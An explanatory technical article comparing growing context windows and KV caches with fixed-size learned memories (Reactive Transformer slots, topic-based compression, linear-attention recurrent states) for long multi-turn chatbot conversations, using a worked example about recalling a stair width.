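# Fixed-size learned memory and growing context windows in long conversations

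## What a language model carries from one turn to the next

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and builds a reply one token at a time. Chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude use a model of this kind to hold conversations made of turns, each consisting of a user message and the model's reply. Conversations can run to hundreds of turns, and late messages often depend on early ones, so the system needs some way to carry the earlier turns forward.

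Most chat models keep every past token available in a context window, which is the largest number of tokens the model can attend to at once. The alternative is a fixed-size memory, a learned store of the past that takes up the same amount of space after three hundred turns as after three. Context windows have grown quickly. Meta doubled its window to 4,096 tokens in July 2023, and *Llama 2* (2023) lists longer chat histories among the reasons. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a model from September 2026, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, about 256 times as many. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text.

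In *Reactive Transformer (RxT)* (October 2025), Filipek proposes a model with a fixed set of memory slots and argues that ever-larger context windows leave the underlying scaling problem of long conversations in place and "merely postpone it at an escalating cost". "Scaling problem" can mean at least three things here, and they don't all have the same answer. It helps to know what happens on an ordinary turn to tell them apart.

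### The hundredth turn

Suppose a conversation has N turns of T tokens each, in Filipek's notation. If T is 500, enough for a short question and a few paragraphs of reply, then 99 × 500 = 49,500 tokens precede the user's hundredth message.

Processing those tokens doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, which were fixed in training. In *A model remembers nothing*, Batitskaia (2026) distinguishes the model from the program around it, which stores the history and selects what to send on each turn, usually all of it. Engineers call the model stateless because it keeps nothing between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide for developers who build on Claude, tells them to send the full history with every request and adds that the earlier replies need not have come from Claude. A developer can therefore write both sides of a conversation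 that never took place, and Batitskaia points out that the model will continue it because it has nothing to check it against.

Even when a server stores a conversation, the model may still receive all of it again before each answer. Anthropic is testing a feature called message threads, in which the server holds the conversation and the developer sends only what is new (a thread expires five minutes after its last request). Batitskaia explains that the server reassembles the whole conversation and gives it to the model before each answer. OpenAI also offers to store conversations, but it still describes each request for text as "independent and stateless" and bills all the earlier tokens as input every time.

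On turn 100 the model receives 49,500 old tokens plus a new message and processes them in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. It then decodes the rest of the reply one token per step. Each step reads the model's weights and everything the computer has stored about the conversation to compute one token, which is why *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) identifies memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, as the limit on decoding. When the reply is finished, the program adds it to the history, so turn 101 starts with a history 500 tokens longer.

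### Attention and the KV cache

The old text has to be there because of attention, the operation through which tokens exchange information. Inside the model every token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes up through a stack of layers. In each layer the model derives three shorter vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token. A good match earns a high score, and the score decides how much of that token's value flows into the current one. In symbols, with q for the query, K and V for all the keys and values so far, and d for the length of a key:

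output = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of values. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own queries.

Batitskaia gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, the nursery rhyme "Mary had a little lamb", then a sentence about Dad reading the paper, then "Mary had a little". At the final "little", one attention head in the twelfth layer put 98% of its attention on "lamb" in the opening sentence, and the model gave "lamb" an 85% probability of coming next. Late in a chat, a model draws on early messages in much the same way, but across far more text.

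Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so its keys and values don't change once the model has computed them. The computer stores the keys and values of every past token in the KV cache so that later tokens can attend to them. Without this cache, the model would have to process the entire conversation again for each new token of a reply.

The size of the cache follows from the shape of the model:

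bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each token leaves both a key and a value. Llama 2 70B, the largest model in Meta's 2023 release, is a convenient example. The file *Platypus2-70B / config.json* on Hugging Face lists the settings that a derived model inherited from it: 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, and a vector of 8,192 numbers divided among 64 query heads, for a head size of 128. Each number takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes.

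2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

The cache for a full window of 4,096 tokens took about 1.3 GB. The hundred-turn conversation above would have taken 16 GB if it had fitted in the window, and a million tokens would have taken about 328 GB. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the same 328 GB for the later Llama-3-70B, which has the same dimensions, and notes that this is more than four of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 processors can hold. Meta had already made the 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values because the cache was becoming a bottleneck. With a separate set for each head, the cache would be eight times larger.

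These numbers are out of date. According to three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model released in September 2026, handles a million tokens in 890 MB. The formula is still worth knowing because its last step is to multiply by the number of tokens. Singh finds that several standard ways to shrink the cache, such as sharing heads or compressing keys and values, reduce the memory each token needs, but the total still grows linearly with the length of the text.

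### Turn 3 and turn 300

Suppose a woman renovating an old house asks a chat model for help over several months. On turn 3 she mentions in passing that the back stairs are 71 centimetres wide. The conversation then moves on to paint, permits, a leaking boiler and a long quarrel with an electrician. On turn 300 she asks whether movers can take a second-hand stove up the back stairs. The stove measures 74 centimetres at its narrowest, so it won't fit, but the model needs the stair width from 297 turns earlier to answer correctly.

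With a window of a million tokens, the 71 she typed in turn 3 is still available at turn 300. The history comes to 149,500 tokens, about 15% of the window, and the cache still holds the keys and values of every token from turn 3, unchanged since then. But the cache keeps growing. At the Llama 2 rate, it goes from 0.33 GB just before turn 3 to 49 GB just before turn 300. The model's attention may also still not pick out the right number among all the other measurements from the renovation.

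Llama 2 had room for eight such turns. When a conversation outgrows its window, the program around the model determines what happens. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's programming interface rejects a prompt that is too long, while a chat program may drop the oldest messages first. For long conversations, Anthropic mainly recommends compaction, which replaces older turns with a written summary. Dropping the oldest messages loses the width of the stairs, and compaction keeps it only if the summary mentions it. A conversation in a million-token window reaches the same choice at around turn 2,000, so Filipek is right in the narrow sense that a larger window postpones that choice.

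A fixed-size memory never fills up in this way. Filipek's design uses a set number of vectors. After every turn, a learned gate mixes in some of the new material and fades some of the old. The memory is as large on turn 300 as it was on turn 3, and the model reads it just as fast. But by turn 300 only a trace of the stairs remains, because 296 later updates have also written to the same vectors. If the gate replaced 1% of every vector each time, about 5% of what turn 3 wrote would be left. Filipek's gates can keep some numbers nearly constant while changing others, so a well-trained memory might preserve a measurement and let the quarrel with the electrician fade. However, all those updates run before anyone has mentioned a stove, so the question on turn 300 can't affect what they keep, whereas a model with a growing window works out what matters after it has seen the question.

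### Three meanings of "scaling problem"

Filipek is mostly concerned with computation and the money it costs. A stateless model receives T tokens on the first turn, 2T on the second and 3T on the third, so the total over a conversation of N turns grows with N²T. With a fixed-size memory, it would grow with N × T. In the hundred-turn example above, the stateless model receives about 2.5 million tokens for a conversation 50,000 tokens long. In a summary he posted the same month, *Reactive Transformer (RxT)* on Hugging Face (2025), Filipek compares this to rereading a book from the beginning for every new page.

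The image describes the model more accurately than the computer it runs on, because a server can keep the KV cache of text the model has already read and reuse it on the next turn, a practice known as prompt caching. The model then skips prefill for the old part of the prompt. *Tutti* (2026), a paper on storing such caches, reports that this can cut the cost per token by up to about 90%. Filipek allows for caching in his comparison. With a stored cache, the prefill work on turn N falls from the order of (N × T)² to the order of T × (N × T), since only the new tokens need processing. This work still grows with N because the new tokens have to attend to all the old ones, as does every token of the reply.

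Prompt caching also creates a storage problem, because the cache has to be kept until the next turn, even if that turn then needs little computation. The problem is worst when a server handles many conversations at once. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, calculate that with a model of Llama 2 70B's dimensions, one conversation of 32,000 tokens takes up about 10 GiB. A hundred of them approach 1 TiB, far more than a single processor can store. Fixed-size memory has its clearest advantage here, because the storage for each conversation doesn't grow. The size of that advantage depends on how little memory caches that grow with the conversation can be made to use, and that amount has been falling fast.

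The remaining meaning concerns use, since a model may have the whole conversation in its window, stored and paid for, and still fail to use it. Anthropic tells its customers that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens rises, an effect it calls context rot, and that more context "isn't automatically better". Filipek goes further. He regards access to every past token as one of the biggest weaknesses of stateless models, and as the main source of the false statements they make in long dialogues, where they mix up information from different moments. His experiments can't support this claim about the largest models, because the biggest model he trained has 160 million parameters and his test of coherence stops after nine turns. But if the claim were true, cheaper and longer windows would not help the woman with the stove, because the model would answer with the width of some other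 stairs even with the 71 in its cache.

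## The case for a fixed set of memory slots

A slot memory keeps the past in a set number of vectors, which the model reads and updates by attention. The idea predates Filipek's work. Qingyang Wu and colleagues published Memformer in 2020, and in 2022 Wu and Zhou Yu published MemBART, which added a memory to an existing model made up of an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. By Filipek's account, MemBART did much better than similar models without a memory, but users had to wait while the encoder read and rewrote the memory before the decoder could start on the reply. The encoder also received only the input, so a reply entered the memory one turn late, when the program sent it back with the user's next message.

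The most striking result for a slot memory came from the Recurrent Memory Transformer, also from 2022. In *Beyond Attention*, Bulatov, Kuratov and colleagues (2024) added ten memory vectors to BERT, a small language model that accepts 512 tokens at a time. They split a long text into segments of 499 tokens and put the vectors in front of the first one. BERT processes the vectors and tokens together, and its outputs at the ten memory positions go in front of the next segment. The model has no gate and no separate machinery for reading or writing memory, so it has to learn both from the task. After training on texts of up to seven segments, it could still retrieve information from texts of 4,096 segments, or about two million tokens, while memory use stayed at 3.6 GB. GPT-4 accepted 32,000 tokens at the time.

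The task was easier than that length suggests. The researchers hid a sentence such as "Daniel went back to the hallway" in unrelated prose and asked at the end where Daniel was. The model picked its answer from a fixed list. A harder version hid two facts and asked a question that required both. The results show that ten vectors can preserve a fact through thousands of updates. The attention patterns show that the model did this by passing the memory on unchanged when a segment contained no fact. But the memory never had to hold more than two facts, and the model had already learned in training what a relevant fact looked like. The renovation conversation is harder in both respects because it contains many measurements, and any of them might matter later.

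### Why a larger window might only postpone the problem

Doubling a context window lets conversations run for twice as many turns, but a conversation that fills the new window sends the model four times as many tokens in total, because each turn resends the earlier ones. Conversations have no natural end, so no window is large enough for all of them, and each extension costs more than the one before. Prompt caching slows this growth in cost but doesn't stop it.

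A fixed-size memory gets around this only if the next reply needs much less than the whole transcript. Filipek thinks it does, and points out that people remember what they were doing ten minutes ago without reviewing the whole day. Most of what the woman and the model said about paint will never matter again. A model that has learned to keep what will matter could answer turn 3,000 as quickly as turn 3, with less irrelevant text to confuse it. He doesn't think written summaries can do the same job, because they are only more text in the prompt. Training can shape memory vectors directly to hold whatever improves later replies.

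Filipek also believes the field chose the wrong approach. MemBART came out in the same year as ChatGPT, whose success made resending the whole history the normal way to build a chat program. Researchers then worked on longer windows and smaller caches, which a model with its own memory would hardly need. So the dominance of large windows may be partly due to timing. But Filipek overstates his case when he writes that stateless models have almost no advantages. One advantage is that they can select the relevant information after the question arrives.

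### One turn of the Reactive Transformer

The Reactive Transformer, or RxT, has a decoder that writes replies, an encoder that reads finished turns, and a memory attention network that updates the slots. Each layer that reads the memory has its own set of slots.

When the woman mentions the stairs on turn 3, the decoder receives that message and nothing from turns 1 and 2. In each layer, the tokens of the message first attend to one another, as in any chat model. Then they attend to the slots. This second step is cross-attention, which means that the queries come from one place and the keys and values from another:

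retrieved = Attention(Q = tokens, K = STM₂, V = STM₂)

STM₂ is the short-term memory after turn 2. Its slots have no order, so their keys don't encode position. The decoder writes the reply one token at a time, attending to the slots for each token. The slots don't change during the reply, so the model can compute their keys and values once and reuse them for every token.

Only then does the memory change. The encoder reads the message and the reply together and turns them into a set of vectors, E₃. Now the slots ask the questions. Each one sends a query to E₃ and collects whatever matches:

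Update₃ = Attention(Q = STM₂, K = E₃, V = E₃)

Finally, a gate mixes the old memory with the update:

STM₃ = (1 − G) ⊙ STM₂ + G ⊙ Update₃

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying number by number. Each value in G sets how much of the new number replaces the old one, from none at 0 to all at 1. Filipek found that this averaging keeps the numbers from growing out of control over many turns, which can happen if the model adds each update to the old numbers.

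The order of these steps is Filipek's main change from MemBART. The update runs after the user has her reply, so she waits for it only if she answers very quickly, since turn 4 can't start until the update has produced STM₃. Because the encoder processes both sides of the turn, the memory can record which question a reply belonged to. Filipek also tried versions in which the slots attend to one another, or to an average of the slots in other layers, before attending to the new turn. The versions with communication between layers did best, and he used them in all his reported models.

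### How a detail fades

In the simplest version of RxT, the update contains material only from the latest turn. Everything older is multiplied by (1 − G) each turn, which makes it easy to calculate how long a detail lasts.

Suppose one number in one slot starts at 0. On turn 3 its update is 1, which represents the width of the stairs, and later turns are about other things and contribute 0. If G stays at 0.1, the number is 0.1 after turn 3, because the gate lets in only a tenth of the update. It then loses half its value every six or seven turns, falling to 0.09 after turn 4, 0.048 after turn 10, 0.0098 after turn 25 and 0.0007 after turn 50. In a real memory, later turns would add their own numbers, and what remained from turn 3 would be a tiny part of the sum. A 16-bit number holds only two to three significant digits, so by about turn 50 rounding would have erased the width of the stairs.

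Making G smaller doesn't fix this. For half of the original signal to survive the 296 updates between turn 3 and turn 300, G would have to be about 0.0023, and then the update at turn 3 would write only 0.23% of the stairs into the slot. No constant value of G both takes in a detail quickly and keeps it for long, so the gate has to open on turn 3 and then stay almost shut for 296 turns.

Filipek's design allows that, because a small network can compute G on every turn from the memory and the new material. He also permits a constant gate, which has the problem just described. The two-million-token experiment is encouraging because Bulatov and colleagues' model learned to leave its memory unchanged when nothing relevant came in. But a number that the gate keeps unchanged to preserve the memory of the stairs can't be used for anything else, and a fixed set of slots holds a limited quantity of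 numbers.

### Training a model to use its memory

A model with a memory won't necessarily use it. Before training, the memory attention network produces noise, which makes the decoder's predictions worse, so the decoder learns to ignore the slots. Once it ignores them, its mistakes no longer give any information about what the slots should have contained. Filipek ran into this problem when he left out the memory's own training stage, and the model's scores at the start of later reinforcement learning fell almost to zero.

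Filipek therefore trains the model in four stages. In the first, the decoder learns to predict the next token of ordinary text while the encoder learns to fill in hidden words. The decoder's cross-attention, which will later read the memory, reads the encoder's output during this stage. That output already contains information about the text the decoder is trying to predict, so the decoder quickly learns to use cross-attention. He adds random noise to the encoder's output so that the decoder also has to learn from the text itself. The second stage does the same with single messages and their replies.

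The third stage trains the memory attention network. Nobody knows exactly what a memory vector should contain, so Filipek uses a substitute target, a weighted average of the old memory and the encoding of the new turn. The network learns to produce vectors that point in roughly the same direction as this average. *RxT-Beta-Micro-Supervised 290M*, a model card from his company, Reactive AI, gives the averaging weights for a later model. The first turn contributes 90% of the target memory, the second contributes 45%, and each later turn contributes five percentage points less than the one before. After six turns, the first makes up about a tenth of the target. Training on these targets gets the slots to contain something the decoder can read, though not necessarily a good memory, so that the decoder doesn't learn to ignore the slots.

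The model only starts learning to remember in the fourth stage, when it trains on conversations of several turns. The decoder no longer receives an encoding of the answer, so it has to rely on what the slots have accumulated. Its prediction errors propagate back through the memory to the encoder, and both learn to store what the decoder needs for later replies.

The length of those conversations matters because a model learns to keep a detail only if something later in its training requires it. Filipek's first models trained on conversations of seven turns, so their training never required them to keep a measurement for 297. Some generalization is possible, since models in the earlier work went from seven segments to 4,096, but they had to keep only one or two facts, and nothing competed for space.

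### Experiments on children's stories

Filipek trained RxT models in four sizes, all tiny by current standards. He trained them on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, and derived the conversations from the same stories. For comparison, he trained one ordinary model with 22 million parameters, which received the whole conversation history on every turn.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Next-token accuracy | Mean coherence score |
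|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 22M | 4.37 | 55% | 2.4 |
| RxT | 12M | 2.74 | 81% | 3.1 |
| RxT (improved training) | 26M | 2.31 | 82% | 3.4 |
| RxT | 100M | 2.50 | 80% | 3.7 |
| RxT | 160M | 2.18 | 82% | 3.8 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4.37 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if choosing among 4.37 equally likely tokens. The smallest RxT model lowered this to 2.74 with about half as many parameters as the ordinary model. Filipek also measured prompt processing time over eight turns. It rose from 0.09 seconds to more than 0.22 for the ordinary model and stayed near 0.06 for RxT.

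These are large differences, and the comparison didn't obviously favour RxT. According to Reactive AI's later model card, *RxT-Beta 3B (A190M & M176+/33M)*, the ordinary model had trained on five times as many tokens before the conversation stage. But it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the memory. RxT's accuracy hardly changes between 12 million and 160 million parameters, and the 26-million model with improved training has a lower perplexity than the 100-million one, so the training method clearly matters a lot. The ordinary model didn't go through the stages in which a decoder learns alongside an encoder. Filipek doesn't report the simple check of wiping RxT's slots before each turn to see how much worse it gets.

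The coherence score has a different weakness, which is that it barely penalizes a wrong detail. It combines the reply's overlap in wording with a reference reply and its similarity in meaning to both that reference and the earlier turns. If the model told the woman that her stairs were 81 centimetres wide instead of 71, nearly every word would match the right answer, and the score would be nearly the same. Filipek didn't test whether his models can return an exact detail from an earlier turn, which is what a user would most want to know about a memory. The score runs from 0 to 10, but he considers 6 to 7 perfect, because no reply can closely resemble all the reference texts at once. The RxT averages are a little over half of that.

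The timing result follows most directly from the design. A model that receives only the newest message should take the same time on every turn, and RxT does. But RxT is also faster on the first turn, when neither model has any history, so part of the difference isn't due to memory. The steady rise in the other model's times suggests that it reprocessed its whole history on each turn. With prompt caching, the rise over eight short turns would probably have been small.

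All of this rests on one small baseline and on conversations so short that any current context window could hold hundreds of them. Filipek chose not to compare against MemBART because he thought it would be unfair to such an old model. He left a comparison with state space models, which carry a recurrent state instead of slots, for future work and called it a priority. He also has a commercial interest in the outcome. A patent on the architecture is pending, and the license requires commercial users to train such models with his company's software or with libraries it has licensed.

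### RxT-Beta and its growing store

Reactive AI intended its next model, RxT-Beta, to settle the question at a more realistic size. It has about 3 billion parameters, with 190 million active per token. Reactive AI wants it to compete with ordinary models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and clearly beat them in long conversations. According to its model card, a full ten-million-token conversation with one ordinary model costs $1,800.

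Each of RxT-Beta's 21 memory layers has 512 working slots for the immediate context and 2,560 short-term slots in ten fragments of 256. A long-term store behind them starts with about 16,000 slots in 64 fragments. When a message arrives, the model compares it with the fragments and brings in the ones that match best. If the message is something like "tell me more", a small classifier labels it a continuation and the model skips the search.

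The company describes the long-term store as extendable, so the memory as a whole isn't fixed in size. Only the amount the model reads on each turn is fixed, at 3,072 slots per layer. The long-term store is a sensible answer to fading, because a fragment about the house's measurements can stay unchanged while the woman argues with her electrician. But it makes the design less simple than the original. If the model picks the wrong fragments on turn 300, it can't use what it stored about the stairs on that turn, even though the information is still there. Another version of the card, Reactive AI's *RxT-Beta 3B (A190M & M192+/44M)*, has 1,024 working slots and adds 512 system slots, so the layout was apparently still changing.

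Reactive AI had planned to strengthen the memory with reinforcement learning, but found this slow and unstable and switched to a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. In the last phase of the new method, error signals travel back through two to ten turns. Reactive AI expects what the model learns to carry over to longer conversations, and plans separate exercises in which the model must retrieve information from more than 50 turns earlier.

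The planned release date was February 2026. A public test version, the *RxT-Beta 3B A190M Supervised Demo*, was online by March with a notice that its developers were still fixing generation errors. Reactive AI warns on the page for an earlier, smaller model, the *RxT-Beta-Micro-AI 270M (Supervised) Demo*, that "memory retention is weak", and on the card for another, with 290 million parameters, that it will slowly forget outdated information. The company also writes that these smaller models beat ordinary ones by an even wider margin than in the paper, this time on real-world text, but gives no figures. By June 2026 Reactive AI was describing a second, improved generation of RxT, and its recent public activity consisted of uploading datasets. It has apparently published no benchmark results for RxT-Beta.

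### Compressing a conversation by topic

Stronger evidence for learned memory in long conversations comes from a different group. In *Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation* (June 2026), Jung, Kim and colleagues treat a conversation as several topics that come and go, and give each topic its own slot, a block of 128 vectors. They report tests on conversations of up to 428 turns.

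When a message arrives, a trained compressor turns it into vectors, and the system measures their similarity to each slot, with a small penalty for slots it hasn't used recently. It retrieves every slot with a similarity above 0.8, or the closest one if none qualifies. A frozen 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model writes the reply from the retrieved slots and the new message, without any of the earlier text. The compressor then condenses the retrieved slots, the message and the reply into a new block. If the message continued an existing topic, the block replaces the closest slot. Otherwise, the system adds the block as a new slot.

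Separate slots deal with fading more directly than a gate does. Three weeks of messages about the boiler would rewrite the boiler slot and leave the stairs slot unchanged. Jung and colleagues also tested gates. Plain replacement gave a perplexity of 8.43. Keeping 70% of the old slot and mixing in 30% of the new block raised it to 9.93, while a learned gate gave 8.50, about the same as replacement. These results are weak evidence against Filipek, because the compressor in Jung and colleagues' tests reads the old slot before it writes the new block, so replacing a slot doesn't throw away its contents.

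Another comparison supports the emphasis on training. ICAE, an earlier compressor, was trained to condense a text only once. When researchers applied it to its own output at every turn, perplexity reached 514, compared with 28 when it condensed the whole history afresh each time. Small errors build up if a model hasn't been trained to work from memory it has already compressed.

The timing tests covered conversations much longer than Filipek's eight turns. On REALTALK, a set of ten real chats that each lasted about three weeks, the system took 3.2 to 3.4 seconds to process a conversation whether it kept 10 turns or 428. The same Llama model, given the full text, took 3.5 seconds at 10 turns and 7.7 at 30, and ran out of memory at 40.

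The quality results are harder to interpret. On a second set of conversations, the system's perplexity was 8.4, against 41.2 for Llama 2 with as much of the history as would fit. But the compressor had trained on conversations from that set and the plain Llama model hadn't. AutoCompressor, another compression method trained on conversations from that set, reached 9.3. When the researchers removed the topic memory in a further experiment, perplexity improved slightly, from 9.36 to 9.20, but the overlap with the reference replies fell sharply. Perplexity is evidently a poor measure of whether a model remembers earlier turns, which is also a problem for Filipek's best results.

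Jung and colleagues tested recall. In one example they print, a user mentions a 10% discount in passing, and the system returns the right figure about 190 turns later, but such successes were rare. The system correctly answered 10.4% of questions about earlier parts of a conversation, against 4.2% for Llama 2 when it was given the text. On LongMemEval, a standard test of memory in chat assistants, the system scored 11.6% against 8.6%. The comparison is weak evidence about large context windows, because much of a long conversation didn't fit in Llama 2's small window.

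The store itself grows during a conversation. On REALTALK, it held an average of 4 slots during the first 50 turns and 62 by turns 351 to 400, or about one new slot every six turns. The number of slots the model reads stays between two and three, and a version with a hard limit of six did about equally well, so the amount read can be fixed even as the store grows. This growth hardly matters in practice, because the store would take about 6,400 turns to reach 1,000 slots at this rate, and searching that many takes less than a fifth of a millisecond. This design also postpones the problem, but to a point that very few conversations would reach.

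One side experiment comes close to a fixed memory. Jung and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, so almost every message counted as a continuation of an existing topic. On LongMemEval, the average number of slots dropped from 18.8 to 1.004, but accuracy fell only from 11.6% to 10.4%. A single slot of 128 vectors did nearly as well as about nineteen such slots, though neither version answered most of the questions correctly.

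## The case for a recurrent state, alone or mixed with attention

A recurrent state is a fixed-size memory that the model updates after every token, whereas Filipek's slots change once per turn. It is usually a set of matrices in each layer, which the layer reads instead of attending to earlier tokens. Learning to predict ordinary text therefore constantly trains the model to use its memory, without the special training stages that keep Filipek's decoder from ignoring its slots. Recurrent models also exist at a far larger scale than Filipek's. The strongest model of late 2026 with publicly downloadable weights keeps a recurrent state in about three quarters of its layers. The rest use ordinary attention, because a recurrent state is bad at recalling exact details from far back in the text.

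### Adding facts to a matrix

Ordinary attention stores the key and value of each token separately. Linear attention, which Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds them all into one matrix S. For a token with key k and value v, the update is

S ← S + v kᵀ

where v kᵀ is a grid with a row for each number in the value and a column for each number in the key. To look something up, the model multiplies the matrix by a query, so the output is S q. The matrix stays the same size however many pairs go into it. If all the keys have length one and are at right angles to one another, a query that equals a stored key returns exactly the right value. Similar keys cause trouble.

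Suppose keys have two numbers and values only one, so that S is a single row of two numbers. The woman's back stairs have the key (1, 0) and the value 71. After this update S is (71, 0), and the query (1, 0) returns 71. Then she mentions that the front stairs are 90 centimetres wide. They are also stairs, so their key is similar, say (0.8, 0.6). The model adds 90 × (0.8, 0.6) = (72, 54), and S becomes (143, 54). A query for the back stairs now returns 143, which is 71 plus 0.8 × 90. A query for the front stairs returns 146.8.

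The original version of linear attention also divides by the total strength of the matches, here 1.8, which lowers the answer for the back stairs to 79.4. The answer mixes the two widths with or without this division. Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, note that newer designs drop the division and rescale the numbers elsewhere in the network.

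Softmax attention can separate them because its exponential function exaggerates small differences between scores. If the model has learned to produce the query (20, 0), the two keys score 20 and 16, so the back stairs get 98% of the weight and the result is 71.3. In linear attention, a longer query only scales both contributions by the same factor. But softmax attention has to apply the exponential to each score separately, so it needs every key, and its cache grows.

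Keys in real models have more than two numbers. In Moonshot AI's Kimi models, each attention head has a 128 by 128 matrix, which codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, describes as 16,384 running sums. A KV cache would use the same amount of numbers to store 64 tokens if the head had its own 128-number keys and values. At most 128 keys of this length can be at right angles to one another, so the keys in a 50,000-token conversation must overlap a great deal.

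### Erasing before writing

The delta rule reduces the damage. Before storing a new pair, the model looks up what the matrix already returns for that key, and then it writes only the difference:

S ← S + β (v − S k) kᵀ

The model computes β for each token, which sets how much of the difference to write. When the front stairs come up, S is still (71, 0) and returns 0.8 × 71 = 56.8 for their key. The correct value is 90, so with β = 1 the model adds 33.2 × (0.8, 0.6), and S becomes (97.56, 19.92). The front stairs then return exactly 90. The back stairs return about 97.6, which is much closer to the correct 71 than 143 was, but would still lead to the wrong answer that a 74-centimetre stove will fit.

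The delta rule works better for corrections. If the woman measures the back stairs again before mentioning the front ones and gets 72 centimetres instead of 71, the key is the same as before, so the delta rule replaces the old width with the new one. Linear attention would add the two widths and return 143.

The matrix (71, 55.3) returns both 71 and 90. The delta rule would gradually approach it if the model could alternate between the two pairs, but in a conversation, a user may mention a measurement only once.

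### Learning what to forget

The delta rule removes an old value only when a similar key appears. Until then, the old value stays in the matrix and interferes with everything else. Gated DeltaNet therefore multiplies the whole matrix by a number between 0 and 1 before each update. The model computes this number from the current token, so it can learn to clear the matrix when the subject changes.

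Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, went a step further with Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA, which has a separate gate for each column of the matrix. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a comparison of such designs, breaks the update into steps. The model fades each column by its own factor, looks up the new key in the faded matrix, compares the result with the new value, and writes the difference:

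S ← S D + β (v − S D k) kᵀ

D contains the gates for the columns. If these gates are all equal, KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet. The write strength β is still one number for the whole matrix.

Separate gates matter more in a memory that updates at every token than in one that updates once per turn. At 500 tokens per turn, the state goes through about 148,000 updates between turn 3 and turn 300. For half of the original signal to survive, a constant gate would have to keep 99.9995% of the matrix at each token. A model with only one gate, set that high, would forget almost nothing, so it would also keep the quarrel with the electrician. KDA can hold a few columns nearly constant and clear the others, much as Filipek's gates can protect single numbers.

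Other current designs vary the same components. RWKV-7 has a gate for each column and can also erase at different strengths in different columns. Mamba-2 has a gate but no delta rule. Its 2026 successor, Mamba-3, also rotates the stored numbers as they fade. *Kimi Linear* reports a comparison on small two-layer models, with sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. KDA was the most accurate at associative recall, in which a model sees many key-value pairs and has to return the value for a given key. It also learned the task much faster than Gated DeltaNet, while Mamba-2 failed at it. This is decent evidence for the delta rule, but 2,048 tokens is only about four turns of the renovation conversation.

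### Memories that train during the conversation

The delta rule can also be seen as a form of training. Gradient descent trains a neural network by measuring an error and adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces it. *Kimi Linear* points out that the delta rule is one such step, where the error is the squared difference between the value the matrix returns and the value it should return. In this view, the matrix is a very small model that is trained on the conversation while the large model processes it.

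In Titans, a design that Behrouz and colleagues published at the end of 2024, the memory is a small neural network whose weights change by gradient steps as the text comes in. Such a network can represent more complicated relations between keys and values than a matrix can. But it still has a fixed number of weights, and Zhou (2026) proves in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* that any fixed-size state can recall only a limited amount.

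*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, Stanford and other institutions, drops the special memory task. The model continues its ordinary training on the text it is reading. It predicts the next token, measures its error and adjusts its weights, which gradually absorb the context. The researchers prepare the model for this with meta-learning, in which they search for starting weights that will help it learn well later. A chat model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Because some of this model's weights change as it reads, a server running it would need a separate copy of those weights for each conversation.

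At 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text better than one with full attention, as measured by loss. It kept this advantage as the context grew, while the other fixed-size methods in the comparison fell behind. Its time per token didn't depend on context length, and at 128,000 tokens it was 2.7 times faster than full attention on an H100 processor.

The result is impressive, but loss, like perplexity, is a poor guide to whether a model will remember the stairs. It averages over all tokens, and nearby text is enough to predict most of them, so forgetting the 71 would barely raise the average. Cabannes and colleagues trained five models whose perplexities differed by only about 1%, and the one with the worst perplexity was the best at retrieving details from long texts.

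### Keeping attention in a quarter of the layers

*Kimi Linear* calls long-context retrieval the main bottleneck for models that use only linear attention. Many builders have therefore chosen hybrid models, in which most layers have a recurrent state and the rest have a growing KV cache. The Kimi Linear model repeats three KDA layers followed by one layer of full attention. It has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Because only a quarter of its layers have a growing cache, it needs up to 75% less cache memory than a comparable model with full attention throughout. Zhang and colleagues report that it also generates up to six times as many tokens per second at a context of a million tokens.

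The team chose the ratio by training small models with different mixtures.

| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

A ratio of three KDA layers to one attention layer did best, but 1 to 1 was practically as good, so the reason to use three KDA layers is mainly that they use fewer computing resources. The team trained models of this kind on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so the table can't show how many attention layers a model needs to find a number 148,000 tokens back.

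A second comparison is more useful for that question. The team trained several large models of the same size on the same 1.4 trillion tokens and tested them on RULER and MRCR with contexts of 128,000 tokens. RULER consists of artificial tasks, many of which require the model to recall facts hidden in a long text. In MRCR, the model has to find one of several nearly identical requests in a long conversation.

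| Model | RULER | MRCR | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 81.3 | 22.6 | 52.2 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 80.5 | 23.9 | 51.2 |
| Kimi Linear | 84.3 | 29.6 | 54.5 |
| Kimi Linear with rotary positions | 78.8 | 22.0 | 51.8 |

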